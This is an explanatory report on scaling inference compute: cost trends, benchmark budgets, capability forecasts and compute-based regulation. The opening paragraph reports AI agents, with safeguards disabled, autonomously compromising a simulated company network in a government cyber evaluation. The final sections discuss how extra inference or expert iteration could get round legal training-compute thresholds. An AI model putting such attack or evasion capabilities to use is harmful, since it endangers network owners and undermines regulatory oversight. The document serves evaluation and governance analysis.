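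By December, agents could handle a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised a simulated company network with stronger defenses in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave the agent a head start.

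### Benchmarks that stop agents early

In RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of open-ended machine learning research tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts with two hours per task. People gained more from extra time and were slightly ahead at eight hours. According to joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR's staff expected the agents' score to level off with more samples, but it kept rising.

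The score in a single RE-Bench run usually levels off. But agents can see their scores as they work, so a simple program can start one attempt after another and keep the best.

Other benchmarks may underestimate agents because the agents don't use all the time available. PostTrainBench allows ten hours to train a small language model, but some Claude and GPT agents stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, though the runs that stopped early might not have improved with more time. PaperBench, which asks for replications of research papers, gave human participants four times as long as the agents.

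Human performance also rises with effort, so comparing people with agents requires results at more than one level of effort. In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If agents and people cost the same per hour, the RE-Bench results would imply a horizon between two and eight hours' worth of spending. The horizon has no finite value if the agent is better at every budget.

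Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which agents have to rebuild existing software from scratch, uses some of the largest token budgets so far. AISI says that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models couldn't. Software suits such long runs because an agent can test each part as it goes and doesn't have to judge the whole program at once.

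### An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical research offers fewer signs of progress than software development, but an agent can still test ideas numerically and check its proofs for errors. In August 2026, Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude obtained a new result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, states that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on a certain vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

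Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself. The model first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

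The new bound came from combining recent work by two groups of mathematicians with a paper from 2000. Subagents then reviewed the proof, searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had found the bound before. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the argument, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude worked with another Anthropic employee on a formal proof in Lean.

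The two sessions together produced 31 million output tokens. AISI's budgets also include everything a model reads, so the figures aren't comparable. In the earlier example with compaction, an agent processes about 64 tokens for every token added to its transcript. At that rate, the agents would have processed about two billion tokens in total, though the true ratio depends on how they worked.

The failed ideas may have helped by ruling out approaches, but the successful session also used many more subagents and went deeper, so it's unclear how much the first 650 attempts helped. Anthropic described one success and didn't say how many similar projects had failed, so we can't estimate how often 31 million tokens would produce a result like this.

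The bound is now obsolete. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had checked it, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until the model overtook him near the end, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line formal proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

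Anthropic does not appear to have published how many tokens, agents or hours that proof took, or what it cost. The length of the formal proof is a poor guide to the compute used. At ten tokens per line, writing 17 million lines once would take 170 million output tokens, but programs may have generated many of those lines. A later version, which Rubinstein checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has only 76,000 lines. Neither length reflects the compute used on failed approaches.

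### Gains beyond the training budget

A model may learn to use only as much compute as it had during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes this from what he calls compute extrapolation, where performance keeps rising with amounts of compute per task that the model almost never used in training. For example, a model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens might stop improving at that length or still be improving at a million.

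One unusually long training task shouldn't change the classification, so Tillman sets the boundary N by the share of training compute. Tasks that used at most N operations each must account for 99% of the total. The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The "slope" p compares actual performance beyond N with the curve f fitted to performance below it:

performance at compute C = f(N) + p · (f(C) − f(N)).

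Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 40% with that budget, and the fitted curve rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The curve then predicts a score of 60% at 10 million tokens. If the model actually scores 50%, p is 0.5. If it also stops improving at 10 million tokens, the ceiling is 100.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to achieve it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize partial progress. If he is right, developers can get the abilities that come from a long run without training on runs of that length throughout.

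Outsiders can't easily test this because developers don't publish how much compute they used per training task. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally kept improving up to larger budgets than the two oldest did. This could be compute extrapolation, or the developers may have trained the newer models on longer tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in models from every release period, which is consistent with either explanation.

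### Reporting curves instead of scores

OpenAI's Noam Brown has argued that evaluators should publish performance as a curve over inference compute. In the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown says that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He also wants developers' preparedness frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute. AISI's experience with The Last Ones supports his argument, because a low token budget would have made a model look unable to carry out an attack that it could complete with 30 million tokens.

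Researchers can plot score against budget without running a separate experiment at each budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached its best score, then calculated what the score would have been if the run had stopped earlier. But an agent that knows it has only a million tokens may work differently from one that expects 50 million. Scores from the early part of a long run can therefore be lower than the model would achieve with a small budget.

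The largest budget still determines the cost. Five runs of 50 million tokens on each of AISI's 71 short exercises would use up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, that is $17,750. With a billion tokens per run, as in MirrorCode, it would be $355,000. Long runs also take time that evaluators may not have before a release. Palazzolo reports in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* that Brown expects models to soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely".

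AISI is trying to identify a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether additional compute still lets agents solve new tasks. A flat performance curve may only mean that the agent stopped early or had poor tools, as the repeated answers in McFadyen and colleagues' runs suggest. AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from low-budget runs, which is difficult when no low-budget run has solved the task.

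The right token limit also depends on the purpose of the test. A developer choosing a model for customers needs scores at budgets those customers can afford, while a safety evaluator must consider what a well-funded attacker could spend. As prices fall, more people will be able to afford the attacker's budget, so a safety test may need to use more compute than most users can buy when the model is released.

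## 2026: deployment costs and capability forecasts

A developer can spread the one-time cost of a training run over every question the model answers, but it pays for reasoning on each question. Suppose training costs $1 billion, a short answer costs $0.01 and an answer with long reasoning costs $0.30.

| Questions answered | Training cost per question | Total with short answers | Total with long reasoning |
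|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.00 | $1.01 | $1.30 |
| 100 billion | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.31 |
| 1 trillion | $0.001 | $0.011 | $0.301 |

Long reasoning raises the cost per question by 29% if a model answers a billion questions, and by a factor of 27 if it answers a trillion, because training then adds almost nothing to the cost of each. Having more users therefore reduces the cost per answer of better training, but not of long reasoning.

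### What developers spend

Leading developers now spend similar amounts on research and on serving users. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

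Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60/40 split. The inference figure is approximate because Epoch AI derived it from press reports of a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. The research share is also less of a one-off cost than the example suggests, because final training runs are a small part of research compute at the companies Epoch AI examined, and a developer has to keep paying for experiments as long as it wants to release better models.

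According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, while revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $5.6 billion in compute costs and $11.6 billion in revenue for the second quarter alone.

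These totals don't separate training from inference, but they do put an upper limit on inference costs. In 2025, inference took about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, all of Anthropic's compute took 48 cents, so inference must have taken less than that, unless the two sources count costs very differently. These figures show that heavier use of reasoning and agents hasn't stopped a developer from earning more than it spends on compute. They don't show that a typical answer became cheaper to produce, since customers may have paid more for longer and more valuable work.

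### The price of a fixed capability

The best model's price can stay high for years while the price of any particular level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

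Epoch AI's overall estimate is a very rough 5 to 10 times a year. Smaller models are matching earlier large ones, developers are training models to reason more concisely, and chips and the software that runs them are improving.

Other estimates are much higher. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model that reached each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the cost of running the tests fell by a median factor of 73 per year. This result depends heavily on the method. Weighting the estimates by their precision gives a factor of 32,000, which drops to 27 without the one score level where the very expensive o1 sets the starting price. An older Epoch AI estimate had a median factor of 50 per year, but Epoch AI now considers it poor evidence because it ignored reasoning models and because developers can tune small models to popular tests. For difficult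 work, it is therefore safer to assume a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

Even that rate may not last. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general. But demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A shortage could keep prices up even while underlying costs fall.

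### Did the gains come from inference?

In a series of essays in late 2025, Toby Ord argued that recent progress relied mostly on spending that recurs with every use. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on the hardest MATH problems. Ord extended its curve of accuracy against tokens back to the length of the older model's answers and estimated that it would lead by only 6 points at that length. He attributed the other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, to chains of thought up to 30 times as long. By the same method, longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on mock AIME problems.

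The percentages depend on how one assigns the credit. Without the extra training, the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the 28-point improvement required both the training and the tokens. Ord's division measures only how much of the improvement disappears if the user won't pay for longer answers.

Ord next compares inference with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's two charts for o1 have no numbers on their compute axes, but Ord judged that each covers about a factor of 100. Over that range, accuracy on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning line is half as steep, going from 20% to 80% by training alone takes 10,000 times the compute rather than 100 times. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, since accuracy rose from about 26% to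 88% as training compute grew by a factor of 10,000.

At first, more reinforcement learning improved models for little extra compute, because developers had done so little of it. If it starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training (the earlier stage, where a model learns to predict text), a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. By Ord's estimate, that tenfold increase helps as much as tripling the length of every answer. Once the two stages use equal compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other developers were close, so further gains from reinforcement learning would soon require large increases in total training compute.

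He also estimated that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times more pre-training compute, would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This assumes that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute, and that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain.

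Epoch AI agreed that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but thought the 10,000-fold figure rested on too little data. The figure comes from a few points on charts without numbers, for one developer's early models on one kind of test. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method produced a slope more than twice that of GRPO, the method used for R1. OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost, and developers have since focused largely on extending it to new kinds of tasks.

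Within 14 months of October 2025, models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a formal proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. These results refute a general slowdown, but they don't settle the 10,000-fold estimate, because developers haven't disclosed how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, larger pre-training runs, better methods or longer reasoning.

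### The hourly cost of an agent

Ord's third argument compares agents with human workers. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he started from a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with the money it may spend on a task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, counting the hours a human would need for the work, not the hours the agent takes. For example, a model that needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon has an hourly cost of $10.

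| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Hourly cost at longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | about $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

The human hourly rate stays roughly constant, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' hourly rates climb steeply towards the end of their range. By these figures, GPT-5 needs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. At its full horizon, o3 costs $525 for work that an engineer would do for $180, and it fails half the time.

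Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their cheapest point. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If this continued, the published trend in time horizons would increasingly describe what agents can do regardless of cost, and practical use would fall further behind it.

He acknowledged the weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and some of them didn't give their answers until the budget had almost run out, which distorts the curves. METR had also estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model, so the figures for o3 and GPT-5 could be several times too high.

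### Bigger tasks or more expensive work?

Redwood Research replied that the bill per task can rise because the tasks are longer or because the model costs more relative to a person doing the same work. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $6 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $48. The bill has grown eightfold because the task is eight times as long, and both models cost 5% of what a person at $120 an hour would charge. If the eight-hour task cost $480 instead, the cost would have risen from 5% to 50% of the human price, and another tenfold rise would make the agent more expensive than a person.

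Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. It explained what to measure but illustrated the idea with invented data and did not provide the measurement.

A critic of Ord's estimates later measured these costs using METR's records of individual runs. The critic divided the cost of each model's successful runs on tasks near its 50% time horizon by the human cost of the same tasks. For recent leading models the typical ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among the tasks the models solved, longer ones were no more expensive relative to human cost than shorter ones. Since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of the human cost.

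The two analyses differ so much because they divide different amounts by the length of the task. The critic found that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length. A time horizon is derived from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so a few expensive successes on four-hour tasks can raise it. Ord's method divides the budget needed for those four-hour tasks by a horizon of less than two hours. The critic calculated that this overstates the typical cost of a success by a factor of 9 to 64.

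An invented example shows why neither number is quite what a customer pays. An agent tries ten two-hour tasks, each worth $240 of human labor. With a high enough spending limit, it solves five, for $1, $1, $2, $2 and $60. Each failed run uses up the full limit.

| Limit per task | Tasks solved | Total spending | Spending per solved task | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 5 | $366 | $73 | 30% |
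| $2 | 4 | $18 | $4.50 | 2% |

The median success costs $2, less than 1% of the human price, but with the high limit the customer pays $73 per solved task, mostly for failures. A low limit avoids nearly all of that cost and loses only one success. This supports the critic's main point, because a company can get most of the benefit without paying for the most expensive attempts. With the low limit, however, the agent solves fewer than half of the two-hour tasks, so its horizon is shorter than the headline figure.

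For METR's software tasks, the critic has the better evidence because it comes from the costs of actual runs and covers more and newer models. But the tasks that a model solves are probably cheaper than others of the same length. When the critic included failed runs, the ratios for o1 and o3 rose noticeably, though there was still no upward trend across models. The records also listed only total tokens, so the critic had to assume an even split between input and output.

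The answer may differ in other fields. In AISI's cybersecurity exercises, raising the token limit 20-fold lengthened the 80% time horizon about sevenfold. Most of the increase in the limit seems to reflect longer tasks needing more tokens, but the token limit per hour of human work still nearly tripled.

If agents cost roughly 3% as much as people, developers could let them spend about 33 times more before the costs were equal. As an illustration, Redwood Research suggests that eight times the compute might double the horizon on easily checked work. At that rate, spending 33 times more would lengthen horizons by a factor of 3.2, as much as five months of progress at the recent pace. This would be a one-time gain on top of the existing trend.

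Better records could settle much of the dispute. Evaluators would need to publish the cost of every run, including failures, at several spending limits, using the same agent software and the prices customers paid. They could then plot the cost per hour of human work completed against the model's release date. Ord would be right if this cost kept rising for the longest tasks each new model can do, and the critic would be right if it stayed flat. To test the argument about reinforcement learning, developers would have to compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training, all with the same number of tokens per answer.

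### Expensive first, then cheap

Ord compared models at the time of their release, so his figures don't cover later changes in cost. In Epoch AI's example, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

If a new ability costs F times what users will pay and its price falls by a factor of g each year, users must wait log(F)/log(g) years. The table uses both ends of Epoch AI's range and Ruiloba Portilla's median.

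| First price, relative to what users will pay | Price falls 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 73 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 24 months | 13 months |

By Ord's highest estimate, o3 costs about three times as much as an engineer. Even if that estimate is correct, the cost would delay practical use by only months. A delay of several years would require a starting price around a hundred times too high, or a much slower fall in prices. Epoch AI thinks the fall could slow down, because models below some size may be unable to act as capable general agents however well developers train them, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their test scores suggest.

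Forecasters therefore need to specify a price as well as a date. One might predict automated programming for 2031 and another for 2035 because the first means a demonstration at any cost and the second means a service that companies can afford. The definition of an "automated coder" in a prominent 2026 timeline model includes efficiency, so a very expensive early version doesn't count.

That model extrapolates the time-horizon trend, with adjustments, and doesn't treat inference as a separate source of progress. One of its creators believes that inference scaling explains only a small part of recent gains, and would assume a slower trend if it explained more. As evidence, the forecaster cites METR's curves for GPT-4o, whose horizon levels off at around ten minutes, and GPT-5, which reaches more than two hours. GPT-5 has little or no cost advantage on ten-minute tasks, but no practical amount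 of inference compute would let GPT-4o do the two-hour tasks. If the tradeoff between training and inference is measured on easy tasks, it can therefore badly understate what better training adds on hard ones.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizons and the compute used for research and training both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They model the growth in time horizons as a result of the growth in compute, so under their model a compute slowdown would affect forecasts of time horizons.

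In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and each further improvement is harder to find. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into growing at λ/β times that rate, where λ measures how much experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

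growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of research and training compute,

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective training compute. Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. A doubling time of seven months would become 14.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same training methods across model sizes. The model predicts that horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes forms a straight line, with the same slope in both families. A shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this result decisive.

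They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A horizon of one month at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a milestone three doublings away is delayed by 21 months, and one ten doublings away by 70 months.

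Spending on compute hasn't slowed yet. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The forecast also assumes that algorithmic progress is limited by experimental compute rather than by researchers. If AI systems can find better algorithms without a matching increase in experimental compute, progress could continue or speed up even when spending slows.

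The model leaves out compute used to serve customers, which competes with research for the same chips. If a developer cuts research from half of its compute to a quarter to meet demand, its research compute halves. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate six months of growth would make up for the cut. Revenue from those customers may pay for the next data center, so more inference won't necessarily reduce research in the long run.

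### Who gets access first

In his essay on AI governance for Forethought, Ord considered what happens if the first AI systems with human-level ability need a great deal of inference compute. Their developers could run only a limited number of copies at first, and performance would depend more on how much a user can pay.

Available compute determines how many copies can run at once. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If half of them ran such a system, about 8,700 copies could work at once if each needed 100 chips, or 870,000 if each needed one. The developer would probably be among the first users, since it pays its own costs instead of the list price and can use a model before releasing it.

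Ord also pointed out that stolen or openly published model weights would be less useful to people without large amounts of compute. This protection is temporary if prices keep falling. If they fall tenfold each year, a task that costs $1 million on release will cost $1,000 three years later.

### Thresholds on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Ruiloba Portilla describes a much stricter international agreement proposed by MIRI's technical governance team. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and additional training of existing models above 10²³, and it would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²².

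Ord thought inference scaling could undermine such limits in two ways. One is that users could give a permitted model enough inference compute to perform like a prohibited one. He worried that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷. If it takes 1.4 factors of ten in inference to make up for each factor of ten in training, closing that gap would take about 16,000 times the inference compute per task. That rate would have to hold over a far wider range than the data cover. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off before reaching that much inference compute, and that models with more training did better at every token budget.

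This makes the threshold less reliable but still useful. A model just below the threshold can perform like one ten times above it if the user can pay for about 25 times the inference. Regulators could allow for this by lowering the threshold or by testing models near it with large inference budgets.

The other way is to use inference during training, in repeated rounds of expert iteration, where each new model learns from the long reasoning of the previous one. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of a full loop in the public data, but cheap inference and small, heavily trained models make one easier to run. Whether this evades a legal limit depends on which computation the law counts. The preamble to the AI Act includes computation for generating synthetic data in the total, but a rule that counted only the final training run would leave it out.

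Models trained with compute just below a fixed threshold would become more capable over time even without inference scaling. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3.5 a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in about 22 months. Training compute can still identify the most capable models at a given time, but models below the threshold can do even more when a user spends more on each task.
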